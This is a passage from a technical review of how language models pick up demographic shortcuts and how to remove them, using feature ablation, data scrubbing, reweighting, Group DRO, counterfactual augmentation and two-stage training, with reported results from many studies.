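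Race was harder to locate than gender but had a larger effect on predicted depression risk. How easily an attribute can be located in a model is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the model's answers. Robbani found a similar mismatch when patching Mistral-7B. Of six pairs of attributes, race combined with political ideology showed the clearest effect, even though it was one of the pairs that the activations represented least faithfully.

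### Splitting activations into features

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction that represents one feature, each f is how active that feature is in the current text, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. They ablate a feature by setting its f to zero and running the rest of the model, and steer with it by raising its f.

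Researchers need to check feature labels in the setting where they will use them. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) found that a feature publicly labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

A probe identified the features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. In two Gemma 2 models, the top feature responded to "African American", but also to cocaine use and imprisonment. Raising this feature while the model judged whether patients might become belligerent increased the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and 80 points in the 9-billion-parameter one. Raising a feature associated with white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.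 None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason.

The steering results show that the feature can change the model's judgement, but they don't measure how much race affects that judgement in ordinary use. Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced.

Ablation worked much better in a simple task than in realistic ones. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, ablating the feature reduced the share who were Black from 88% to 46%. Asking the model to avoid stereotypes reduced it to 64%. But when the models had to reason about real notes or detailed cases, ablating all the identified race features changed the preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of five tests. The researchers suggest that in realistic notes, race is spread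 across features that also carry clinical information.

Researchers can also use sparse features to directly compare the information a probe detects with the information a model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features by their weight in a probe and by their effect on the model's true-or-false answers. Changing the features that mattered only to the probe altered the probe's output but not the model's behaviour.

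### Removing gender from a profession classifier

If gender predicts the label perfectly in the training data (λ is infinite in the earlier formula), the data cannot show which of the two the classifier should learn. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) proposed a method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the features behind the classifier's predictions and decides which of the two it should learn.

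They tested it on the Bias in Bios biographies with Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the model's activations, then estimate how much its predictions would change if each sparse feature were zero. This identified 67 important features.
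2. Have a person read the texts that activate each feature and mark the features that are irrelevant to the profession. The researchers marked 55, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Ablate the marked features.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same skewed data, with those features still missing.

Before these changes, the classifier labeled 61.9% of the balanced test set correctly, but its output matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. It must therefore have been correct on about 99% of the biographies that fitted the training pattern and only about 25% of the others. Ablation raised profession accuracy to 88.5%, and retraining raised it to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data (93.0%).

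Retraining on the skewed data did not bring the shortcut back because most of the gender information was no longer available. Human judgement also worked well for choosing which features to remove. Ablating the 55 features that most affected gender predictions, which the researchers could identify only with balanced labels, gave the same profession accuracy as ablating the human-chosen features but lower accuracy in the worst cell (62.9%, compared with 76.0%). The researchers could not choose individual neurons by judgement because they could interpret almost none of them.

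### A faster method on larger models

SHIFT estimates each feature's effect by running calculations backwards through the language model, which becomes slow for large models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with a regression. The method, CircuitLasso, records the sparse features at one layer and trains a linear classifier to predict the profession from them. A penalty on weight size pushes most weights towards zero. A person then inspects the features with large weights and removes those related to gender.

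The next table shows accuracy on balanced test data. Gender leakage is how well the classifier predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of gender and profession.

| Model and method | Profession accuracy | Gender leakage | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso | 90.5% | 50.1% | 75.8% |
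| Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2% | 50.6% | 88.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, original classifier | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B, CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 52.8% | 92.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original classifier | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso | 81.5% | 50.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso with retraining | 96.9% | 50.5% | 91.5% |

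Removing the gender features brought leakage close to 50% on all three models, but on Gemma-2-2B the classifier still got only about half of the worst group right. The remaining weights may have favoured one profession, because they had been balanced against features that were now missing. Retraining would correct such an imbalance, and it raised worst-group accuracy to about 90% on every model.

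CircuitLasso's main advantage over SHIFT is speed. With retraining, the two methods had similar accuracy, but on Gemma-2-9B CircuitLasso took 125 seconds and SHIFT took 1,056. Neither figure includes the time a person spends interpreting features. A simpler linear probe on the same features, with the irrelevant ones removed, also came close on Gemma-2-9B, reaching 95.0% profession accuracy and 91.0% in the worst group.

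These tests are favourable to feature removal because they involve two very different professions and a shortcut the researchers already knew about, and because gender is easy to recognise in features for pronouns and names. A feature for formal writing may be harder to judge, since it could indicate education, class or simply the type of document.

### Removing bias without removing recognition

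A model sometimes needs to recognise demographic information, for example to identify whom a text describes. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether Gemma-2-9B kept this ability after they removed features linked to stereotypes. The model matched 400 names to a race or gender, which requires recognition. It also assigned a race, gender or education level to 41 professions.

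They measured bias as the distance between the model's answers and a reference distribution:

KL = Σ P(c) log [P(c) / R(c)]

Here P(c) is the share of answers in category c and R(c) is the reference share. The result is zero if the two distributions match. For race and gender, every category had the same reference share. For education, the reference shares came from US labour statistics.

Shan and Mueller selected features mainly by attribution, which picks features with a large estimated effect on the answer, and by correlation, which picks features that tend to be active when a particular demographic label is present. They removed the top 100 features in each layer.

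| Features removed | Change in bias for that attribute | Change in name recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, by attribution | −6.1% | +0.8% |
| Race, by attribution | −34.2% | −2.1% |
| Education, by attribution | +75.5% | Not applicable |
| Education, by correlation | −30.7% | Not applicable |

For race, the researchers removed about a third of the measured bias with little loss of recognition. But the result depended heavily on the choice of features. Removing race features selected by correlation on the profession task lowered name recognition by 14.5% and barely reduced bias. For gender, the removal preserved recognition but left most of the bias, and the scores for nearly all professions stayed the same.

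Removing influential features can make predictions worse, as it did for education. After ablation by attribution, the model answered "Bachelor's degree" for many professions regardless of what they require, and it gave this answer every time for teachers. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse". The removed features apparently helped the model distinguish between professions, so without them it defaulted to a common answer. Many of the top features responded to formal or technical language rather than explicit demographic words.

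Their results support a partial separation between stereotyping and recognition, but do not establish a general method for removing stereotyping while keeping recognition. Even the successful race ablation increased bias for janitors and carpenters, although it reduced bias for engineers and sheriffs.

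## Removing and rebalancing attributes in the training data

Developers can change the fine-tuning data so that the attribute no longer helps predict the label, instead of editing a trained model's activations. They can delete the attribute, change the weight of each combination of attribute value and label, or add copies of examples with the attribute value changed.

### Deleting the attribute

Scrubbing means deleting the words that reveal an attribute before training. It removes the shortcut completely only if those words are the only difference between groups with the same label. For biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues write this condition as

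P(x̃ | woman, y) = P(x̃ | man, y)

where x̃ is the scrubbed text and y is the occupation. If the condition holds, nobody can guess a surgeon's gender from a scrubbed biography better than by chance.

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted each person's first name and 11 words, such as "she", "his" and "mrs", from biographies. They trained classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text, using the biographies of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of 21 occupations. A classifier that used only which words were present was right 65.5% of the time, and a neural network was right 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most informative remaining words included "women", "husband" and "mother". So many other words correlated with gender that deleting them all would not have been feasible.

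Scrubbing still reduced the gender gaps, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. The correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

A calculation shows how much of a shortcut could survive scrubbing. Suppose men are 95% of attorneys and 5% of paralegals, and the scrubbed text contains one clue that indicates the right gender 68.2% of the time. The clue then points to a man for 66% of attorneys and 34% of paralegals. The shift in log-odds, λ, falls from 2.94 to 0.68, so when the clue points to a man, the model multiplies the odds of "attorney" by about 2 instead of 19. If the clue is right 87.7% of the time, the factor is still about 5.

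In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job profiles, combining each profile with 40 names so that the men and women had the same qualifications. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, but a simple classifier based on word frequencies still identified the gender for 82.5% of the résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The strongest clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for "specialist" that the models used more often for women. The classifier could barely distinguish résumés written for German names from those written for Turkish names.

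The profiles contained no information about gender, so these clues must have come from the models that wrote the résumés. A company that uses a language model to tidy up applications before removing the names could therefore introduce gender clues.

People's own writing also reveals demographic information, even after direct statements of it are removed. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that directly stated a person's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then asked Llama 3.3 70B to infer demographics from the rest. It correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men and 50% of the women, or about 76% of people overall. Labeling everyone a man would have been correct for 66%.

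The model's explanations for its guesses often included the claim that technical questions suggested a man. After scrubbing, a shortcut may therefore depend on what people write about instead of their gender. A woman who asks about Linux could get the prediction that the training data associate with men.

Several weak clues to a person's gender can add up to a strong one. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. They chose details stereotypical of a gender and an ethnic group. Gemini 3 Flash identified gender no better with only the languages than with none of the details (F1 of 0.47). Its F1 rose to 0.77 with languages and activities, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with all four.

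A model that can infer an attribute doesn't necessarily use it, but Tan and colleagues also found differences in hiring decisions. They asked 18 models to choose between each résumé and an otherwise identical one without the added details. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The researchers prompted these models without fine-tuning them, and the added details were more stereotypical than those in most real résumés.

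Scrubbing only the training data can also leave a model sensitive to the deleted words. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a network on scrubbed biographies, then tested it on biographies that still contained "she". It gave more attention to that word than a network trained on unscrubbed text did. Its initial word representations, learned from other text, apparently linked "she" to gender clues that had survived the scrubbing. Pretrained language models contain many more such associations, so developers would need to scrub the inputs at prediction time too.

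### Balancing the cells

Developers can instead leave the attribute in the text and remove its correlation with the label. Suppose a training set has 500 attorneys and 500 paralegals with the same 95% skew. The table shows three ways to balance the four combinations of occupation and attribute.

| | Male attorneys | Female attorneys | Male paralegals | Female paralegals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
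| Original examples | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 1,000 |
| After subsampling | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| After oversampling | 475 | 475 | 475 | 475 | 1,900 |
| Weight per example | 0.526 | 10 | 10 | 0.526 | – |
| Total weight | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |

Subsampling discards examples from the larger cells until all four are the same size, which here means losing 90% of the data. Oversampling repeats each example in the smaller cells 19 times. Reweighting uses every example once but multiplies its loss by

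w(s, y) = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

where s is the gender, y is the occupation and the probabilities are shares of the training set. For a male attorney the weight is (0.5 × 0.5)/0.475, or 0.526, and for a female attorney it is (0.5 × 0.5)/0.025, or 10.

With any of these methods, men make up half of the attorneys and half of the paralegals. The shift λ(man) is then log(0.5/0.5) = 0, as is the shift for a woman, so gender no longer helps the model lower its loss. Experiments by Matton and colleagues suggest that this works well in practice, since their models scored about 0.94 on the reversed test after training on balanced data.

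Subsampling can discard much more of a natural dataset. In the Bias in Bios training set, the smallest of the four cells contains 173 male paralegals, so making the cells equal would leave only 692 of 22,315 biographies, or 3%. But λ is zero whenever men are the same share of both occupations, even if that share isn't 50%. Men are 15% of the paralegals, so a developer could keep all the paralegals, all 8,105 female attorneys and 1,441 of the male attorneys. That would leave 10,692 biographies, or 48%, though attorneys would still greatly outnumber paralegals.

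Reweighting keeps all the data but gives a few examples much of the weight. In the table, 50 of the 1,000 examples carry half the weight. A standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 190, so a weighted average over this dataset is about as noisy as an average over 190 equally weighted examples.

A large model may also memorise those 50 people. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a large network can fit its minority examples almost perfectly while still relying mainly on the shortcut for everyone else. Once the loss on those examples is close to zero, multiplying it by 10 has little effect.

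Balancing also requires developers to know which attribute causes the problem. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), methods that use group labels generally improved performance on unbiased test data when the groups were based on the shortcut attribute. Other groupings generally made performance worse.

The number of cells to balance grows quickly with the number of attributes. Two genders, six age bands, five racial groups and four levels of education give 240 profiles, and a five-point rating scale turns these into 1,200 cells. Most would be empty in a dataset with a few hundred annotators. If only one annotator has a particular profile, balancing can't separate the effect of the profile from that person's rating habits.

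Finally, λ should not be zero when the attribute is real evidence about the outcome. If one group has a higher risk of diabetes for reasons that the rest of the patient's record doesn't capture, a model trained on balanced cells will underestimate that group's risk and overestimate the other's.

### Focusing on the worst cell

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the training objective instead of fixing the weights in advance. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the average loss in whichever cell has the highest loss:

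min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and L_g is the average loss in cell g.

Two models on the skewed data above illustrate the difference. The first uses only gender and gives the expected occupation a probability of 95%. Its loss is 0.05 in the two large cells and 3.00 in the two small ones, which averages 0.20. The second always predicts 50%, so its loss is 0.69 in every cell. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss and therefore favors the first model (0.20 against 0.69), while group DRO minimizes the loss in the worst cell and therefore favors the second (0.69 against 3.00). From there, the model can reduce its worst-cell loss only by learning from the content.

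The algorithm keeps a weight for each cell. At every step it multiplies each weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small constant, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model on the weighted loss. This shifts training towards cells where the model does badly. If a cell has a high loss because many of its labels are wrong, training will also put more weight on those wrong labels.

Memorisation is also a problem here, because a model that fits every training example has no worst cell left to improve. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019 that Group DRO performed well on the worst group when they combined it with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

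Just Train Twice, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues introduced in 2021, does not need group labels on the training data. Developers train a model briefly, then train a new one with extra weight on the training examples the first got wrong. If the first model uses only gender, it will misclassify exactly the 50 examples in the small cells, and giving them a weight of 19 would balance the data. But if it has also learned from the content, its errors may be mostly ambiguous or mislabelled biographies. Developers still need group labels for a validation set, according to *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025).

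Most of the evidence for these methods comes from older and smaller models. The text experiments in that 2025 paper used BERT, which dates from 2018. Newer methods also outperform Group DRO on some standard benchmarks. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that its method, which learns a separate weight for each training example, achieves higher worst-group accuracy than Group DRO with fewer group labels.

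*RobustDebias* (2026) applies distributionally robust optimisation to language models, but it can define groups by subject, with sentences that use gendered language in one group and those that use religious terms in another. Reducing the highest loss among such groups would not necessarily stop a model from treating male and female attorneys differently.

Newer language models still need a remedy for shortcut learning. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which mentions of identity groups often occur with toxic labels. All three models were less accurate on comments that did not fit this pattern. Sun and Troitskii did not compare their own remedy with reweighting or Group DRO, and no one appears to have tested Group DRO or Just Train Twice on current large language models.

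### Adding counterfactual copies

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each training example with the attribute changed and the label kept. In the skewed set of attorneys and paralegals, each of the 475 male attorneys gains a female copy and each of the 25 female attorneys gains a male one. All four cells then contain 500 examples, which makes λ zero without discarding any data.

Augmentation can also remove differences that remain after balancing. If female attorneys practise family law more often than male attorneys, a mention of family law still predicts the label differently for women and men in a balanced dataset. With perfect counterfactual copies, every description of a legal practice appears once for each gender, so gender adds no information about the label beyond what the description provides.

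The method assumes that the true label would stay the same if the attribute changed. This is reasonable for an occupation, since a paralegal with the same duties is still a paralegal. It can fail in several other cases:

- The label is a person's own answer. Changing an annotator from a woman to a man and keeping the rating of 4 tells the model that a man would have given the same rating, which nobody has checked.
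- The attribute affects the outcome. If 12% of one group and 7% of an equally large group have diabetes, both groups have a rate of 9.5% after augmentation.
- The text is about the attribute. An insult aimed at women may not be equally offensive, or even make sense, when it is aimed at men.

A model that has learned to ignore an attribute everywhere will do badly where the attribute matters, so developers need to test those cases separately. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this for a related method, which uses reinforcement learning to reduce differences between responses to matched prompts. It reports smaller differences where demographics are irrelevant, while the models still adapt their responses where demographics matter.

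### What faulty edits do

The quality of counterfactual copies depends on the edits, and some edits may fail to change the attribute at all. In the skewed example, if a share f of the edits fail, men make up 50% + 45% × f of the attorneys after augmentation, and women make up the same share of the paralegals. If 10% fail, men are 54.5% of the attorneys and λ is about 0.18, so the shortcut is still much weaker than before augmentation.

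Partial edits are harder to notice. If the edit leaves a proxy in place, such as the name of a women's college, the original and the edited copy both contain it, and the proxy remains as strongly correlated with the label as before. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that changing "she" to "he" in a biography does not necessarily produce what a man would have written about himself.

A language model can make more thorough edits, but it may introduce patterns of its own. Suppose a developer adds only the missing examples, 450 rewritten texts about female attorneys and 450 about male paralegals. Each occupation has the same number of rewritten texts, so writing style alone doesn't predict the label. But all the rewritten texts about women are about attorneys, while most of the original ones are about paralegals, so a model could learn to predict occupation from style and gender together. The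 rewriting may also add gendered wording, as it did in the German résumés.

For their test set, Matton and colleagues, who also used a language model to make the edits, started with biographies of 48 male and 243 female paralegals and kept only those that the model could write in male, female and neutral versions. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it may exclude biographies in which gender is closely tied to the content, where edits are most likely to fail. No study appears to have deliberately varied the quality of the edits and measured the effect on a fine-tuned model.

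### Balancing with generated text

Zhou and colleagues compared deletion, subsampling and generated text in sentiment classification. The shortcuts they studied were subjects such as food or music, not demographic attributes. To balance the reviews that mentioned food, they took reviews that had the underrepresented label but did not mention food, and had ChatGPT add a mention of it while keeping the sentiment. In one case, ChatGPT added a sentence about a small café with few choices to a negative review of a zoo.

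They measured bias as the difference between a subject's effect on accuracy for positive texts and its effect for negative texts. If mentioning food raises accuracy on positive reviews by 5 points and lowers it on negative ones by 4 points, the bias is 9 points. The table shows the bias for DistilBERT, a small language model, both as an average over eight subjects and separately for three of them.

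| Training data | Average | Music in film reviews | Style in shoe reviews | Colour in shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.90 | 12.07 | 11.56 | 1.38 |
| Ten most associated words masked | 4.41 | 8.28 | 10.29 | 5.94 |
| Subsampled | 3.43 | 7.71 | 9.79 | 2.54 |
| Generated text added | 2.74 | 4.05 | 9.16 | 2.06 |

Adding generated text reduced the average bias by 44%, compared with 30% for subsampling and about 10% for masking. It also raised average accuracy from 79.2% to 80.4% on texts that mentioned the subject, while subsampling lowered accuracy on about half of the subjects. The patterns were similar with Llama 2 7B.

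The results varied widely between subjects. The bias for style hardly changed, and all three methods increased the bias for colour. The researchers selected these eight subjects because their original bias was above one point, so part of the average improvement may be due to chance. Balancing the labels of texts that mention a subject doesn't fully remove its correlation with the label if the remaining texts are unbalanced. If half of the reviews that mention food are positive but 70% of the others are, mentioning food becomes a clue that a review is negative.

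### Fine-tuning on data adjusted for fairness

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about data remedies for newer language models. The researchers used three datasets of personal records to predict whether people would earn over $50,000, reoffend or default on a payment. They examined two attributes in each dataset (sex and either race or age), which made six tasks. They converted every record into a text list of its features and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on the full training data.

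Besides ordinary fine-tuning, the study tested three methods that adjust the data first. CoT changes the data to weaken correlations that involve the demographic attribute. LTDD uses linear regression to find features associated with the attribute and removes the associated part of each. FairMask replaces the recorded attribute with one that a model estimates from the other features.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, where a model sees 16 solved examples in its prompt and its weights do not change. Fine-tuning was significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons (72.2%), which covered three fairness measures for each of the six tasks. They also compared fine-tuning with eight established fairness methods applied to simpler models, such as logistic regression and random forests. Fine-tuning had a better average in 11 of the 18 comparisons, but none of the 11 differences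 was statistically significant.

The next table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two tasks. The gap is the percentage-point difference between two groups in how often the model predicts the favourable outcome. F1 measures how well the model predicts both outcomes.

| Adjustment before fine-tuning | Income: gap by sex | Income: F1 | Reoffending: gap by race | Reoffending: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
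| None | 16.8 | 0.814 | 43.2 | 0.670 |
| CoT | 16.1 | 0.815 | 11.7 | 0.664 |
| LTDD | 1.7 | 0.568 | 8.7 | 0.554 |
| FairMask | 13.3 | 0.803 | 20.9 | 0.667 |

CoT removed most of the racial gap in predictions of reoffending with almost no loss of accuracy, but it barely changed the gap between men and women in predictions of income. LTDD nearly eliminated the gap in income predictions, but F1 fell sharply. A model that predicts the same outcome for nearly everyone has almost no gap, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a model has replaced the shortcut with better evidence.

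GPT-4o-mini's racial gap probably did not come only from the fine-tuning data, since it was 60.8 points before the model saw any examples and fell to 43.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Simpler models trained on the same records without any fairness method had an average gap of 28.7 points, and Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 22.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of GPT-4o-mini's larger gap may therefore reflect associations from pretraining that fine-tuning only partly corrected.

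The lack of a significant advantage over the established methods doesn't prove that the two approaches are equally fair. Li and colleagues used a single training-test split for fine-tuning and repeated only the evaluation, so their tests don't measure how much the results would vary with different training data. The records also have a separate field for each attribute, which makes adjusting them much easier than finding every clue to gender in a biography.

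## Training on demographic data and task labels in separate stages

Developers who simulate particular groups of people must keep the demographic attribute, but they can control what else the model learns when the attribute is present. In two-stage training, the model first learns what is typical of each group from data that contain no target labels. The developers then freeze the weights that hold this information and train a small new component on the target task.

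Separate training stages are meant to stop the model from linking an attribute such as education directly to the label while learning little from the group's typical survey answers. The model can't learn that link during a survey stage that has no target labels.

### How BELIEFSIM separates the stages

Borah and colleagues used this approach to predict whether a person would judge a news claim to be true. In the survey stage, they froze the language model and trained a small "belief head" to predict how a demographic group answers questions from the World Values Survey:

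p(y | q, d) = softmax(W h(q, d) + b)

Here q is the survey question, d is the group (for example, women) and h(q, d) is the frozen model's representation of both. The head gives a probability for each possible answer y, and training changes only W and b.

The belief head learns the whole distribution of a group's answers, not just the most common one. Its loss is the KL divergence between the real and predicted shares of each answer. If 60% of a group answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question, a prediction of 75% gives a divergence of about 0.05, and a prediction of 89% gives about 0.28. The average divergence was 0.051 for Qwen2.5-14B, 0.087 for Mistral 7B and 0.287 for Llama 3 8B.

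In the claim stage, the researchers also froze the belief head and trained a new head to predict the person's judgement:

p(y | x, d) = softmax(U [h(x); z(d)] + c)

Here x is the prompt containing the claim, and y is either "true" or "misinformation". The belief vector z(d) lists ten probabilities from the belief head, and the square brackets mean that it is appended to h(x). Training changes only U and c.

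The survey stage used 126 questions and six groups, two each for gender, age and education. This gave about 750 examples, which the researchers increased to 1,250 by translating questions into another language and back. The claim stage used about 33,100 training and 5,100 validation examples from the two studies behind the prompting tests described earlier. The final test used 7,000 judgements from a later study with different participants.

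Other researchers have trained models on survey data in similar ways, mainly to improve the models' predictions of survey answers. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) also minimises the KL divergence from each group's real answers, but uses LoRA to adapt the language model itself. *AlignSurvey* (2025) fine-tunes models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a general collection of social data, then on specific survey tasks.

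### Accuracy on new participants

Borah and colleagues compared their method with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on the claim data alone. They also tested a two-stage LoRA version, which adapts the language model in both stages instead of training only the heads. The table shows the share of people's judgements that each model predicted correctly.

| Training | Tested on | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Mistral 7B |
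|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, LoRA | Original studies | 0.750 | 0.760 | 0.740 |
| Two stages, LoRA | Original studies | 0.809 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Two stages, heads only | Original studies | 0.793 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| One stage, LoRA | New participants | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.650 |
| Two stages, LoRA | New participants | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.887 |
| Two stages, heads only | New participants | 0.884 | 0.924 | 0.884 |

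Two-stage training raised accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points on the new participants, but by only 3 to 6 points on held-out judgements from the original studies. The choice between LoRA and heads changed accuracy on new participants by only 3 points with Qwen and less than 1 point with the other two models.

The one-stage models did worse on the new participants than on the original studies, while the two-stage models did better. Borah and colleagues suggest that the later study may have been easier to predict because its claims came from a standardised test, but that should have helped the one-stage models too. The one-stage models may have learned something that did not carry over to the new participants, possibly a demographic shortcut.

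The two-stage models also had survey data and additional training that the one-stage models lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that separating the stages caused the improvement. A fairer baseline would train on the survey answers and the claim judgements together, so that only the order of training differed.

### What the belief vector can contribute

The formula for the claim stage limits what the belief vector can do. Since the head is linear, the log-odds that a person judges a claim to be true are

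log-odds = u · h(x) + v · z(d) + constant

where u and v are trained weights. If z depends only on the group, as the formula indicates, v · z(d) is the same for every claim. It can make a group more or less likely to believe claims in general, but it can't represent a distrust of scientists that makes people believe a rumour about vaccines and has no effect on a rumour about an election.

The vector can also act as a label for the group. There are only six groups, and six different lists of ten numbers will almost always let a linear head give each group whatever shift in log-odds fits the training data. The head can then use the vector as it would use the words "man" or "woman", even if the numbers describe the group's beliefs inaccurately.

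Group information can also reach the head through h(x), because the prompt in the claim stage still includes the person's demographic attribute, along with up to two of their judgements of other claims. This allows the effect of a group to vary between claims, but it also lets the model predict the label directly from the attribute, which the separate stages were supposed to prevent. If the belief head also reads this prompt, its output can vary with the claim but contains no information that h(x) lacks.

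The results also give little evidence that accurate beliefs mattered. Llama's belief head had more than three times the KL divergence of Mistral's, but both models predicted 88.4% of the new participants' judgements correctly. With only three models, other differences between them could hide an effect of the beliefs.

### Overlap between the claims

The models may instead have learned how people usually respond to particular claims. The later study took its claims from the pool used in the earlier study, in which 409 people judged the same 100 claims. A model can therefore be trained on hundreds of judgements of a claim and then predict the most common answer for new people. If 90% of participants reject a claim, predicting rejection is right 90% of the time without any information about the person.

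Borah and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but argue that it matters less than an overlap in participants would, because they aim to predict how new people respond to a fixed test. That is reasonable if the model will only be used with those claims, but it leaves open whether the model has learned how beliefs affect people's judgements. It would need to have learned this to simulate reactions to new misinformation.

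Some of the accuracy figures fit the simpler explanation that the models learned the most common answer to each claim. Models that had all done this would get nearly identical scores, and the three heads-only models scored 0.793, 0.792 and 0.792 on the original studies, although Qwen is almost twice as large as the others.

Without fine-tuning or any information about the person, models averaged 88.9% accuracy on the 100-claim study, which also suggests that the claim alone is highly informative. However, this figure is hard to interpret because the paper gives five of the seven models exactly the same accuracy for matching people's judgements as for matching the truth, so it may have reported one measure as both.

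Claim overlap doesn't fully explain the advantage of two-stage training, because the one-stage models learned from the same claims. For overlap to explain the whole advantage, the one-stage models would have had to be worse at remembering the usual answers or at applying them in the later study.

### Flip rates after fine-tuning

The next table shows the fine-tuned models' flip rates when Borah and colleagues removed or altered the demographic information. They call one version "full fine-tuning", by which they appear to mean the two-stage LoRA models.

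| Model | Version | Original studies | New participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Full fine-tuning | 2.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Heads only | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Full fine-tuning | 1.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Heads only | 0.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Full fine-tuning | 3.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | Heads only | 0% | 0% |

The flip rates are much lower than in the tests of prompted models, where changing a persona's education flipped about a third of Llama's predictions. But the paper gives no flip rates for the one-stage models, so we can't tell whether separating the stages lowered the rate or whether any fine-tuning on these claims would have.

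The heads-only models may also produce labels without using any information about the person. Removing the demographic information changed none of their labels for the new participants, so their high accuracy can't have depended on a participant's group, unless the researchers left the belief vector unchanged in this test.

Qwen with full fine-tuning is the only model in the table that changed many of its predictions on the new participants. It changed 11.0% of them, and its accuracy fell by 10.3 points. Because there are only two possible labels, about 10.6% of all predictions went from right to wrong and only 0.4% from wrong to right. Either the demographic information was useful to this model, or removing it made the input too different from the model's training data.

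### Controls that could settle the question

Borah and colleagues leave testing on unseen claims to future work. They also do not report results for the other controls below, most of which would require retraining only a small head.

| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Train the head on the claim alone | Whether information about the person improves accuracy at all |
| Give each person a randomly chosen group's belief vector | Whether the vector contributes any useful information |
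| Exchange the groups' vectors and keep the exchange fixed in training and testing | Whether the vector's content matters, or only that it identifies the group |
| Test on claims that do not appear in training | Whether the model has learned more than the usual answer to each claim |
| Train on survey answers and claim judgements together | Whether the order of training matters |

If replacing the belief vectors with random ones lowers accuracy but a fixed exchange of vectors between groups doesn't, the model is using the vectors to identify the group. The fixed exchange would also have to lower accuracy if the beliefs themselves mattered. The test would be stronger with many more than six groups, because a linear head can easily adapt to the exchanged vectors when there are so few.

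*Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?* (Hung, Lauscher and colleagues, 2022) shows why such controls matter. The study first trained a multilingual version of BERT to fill in missing words in customer reviews and predict the writer's gender or age group, then fine-tuned it to classify reviews by sentiment and topic. A control model filled in missing words in the same reviews but received no demographic labels.

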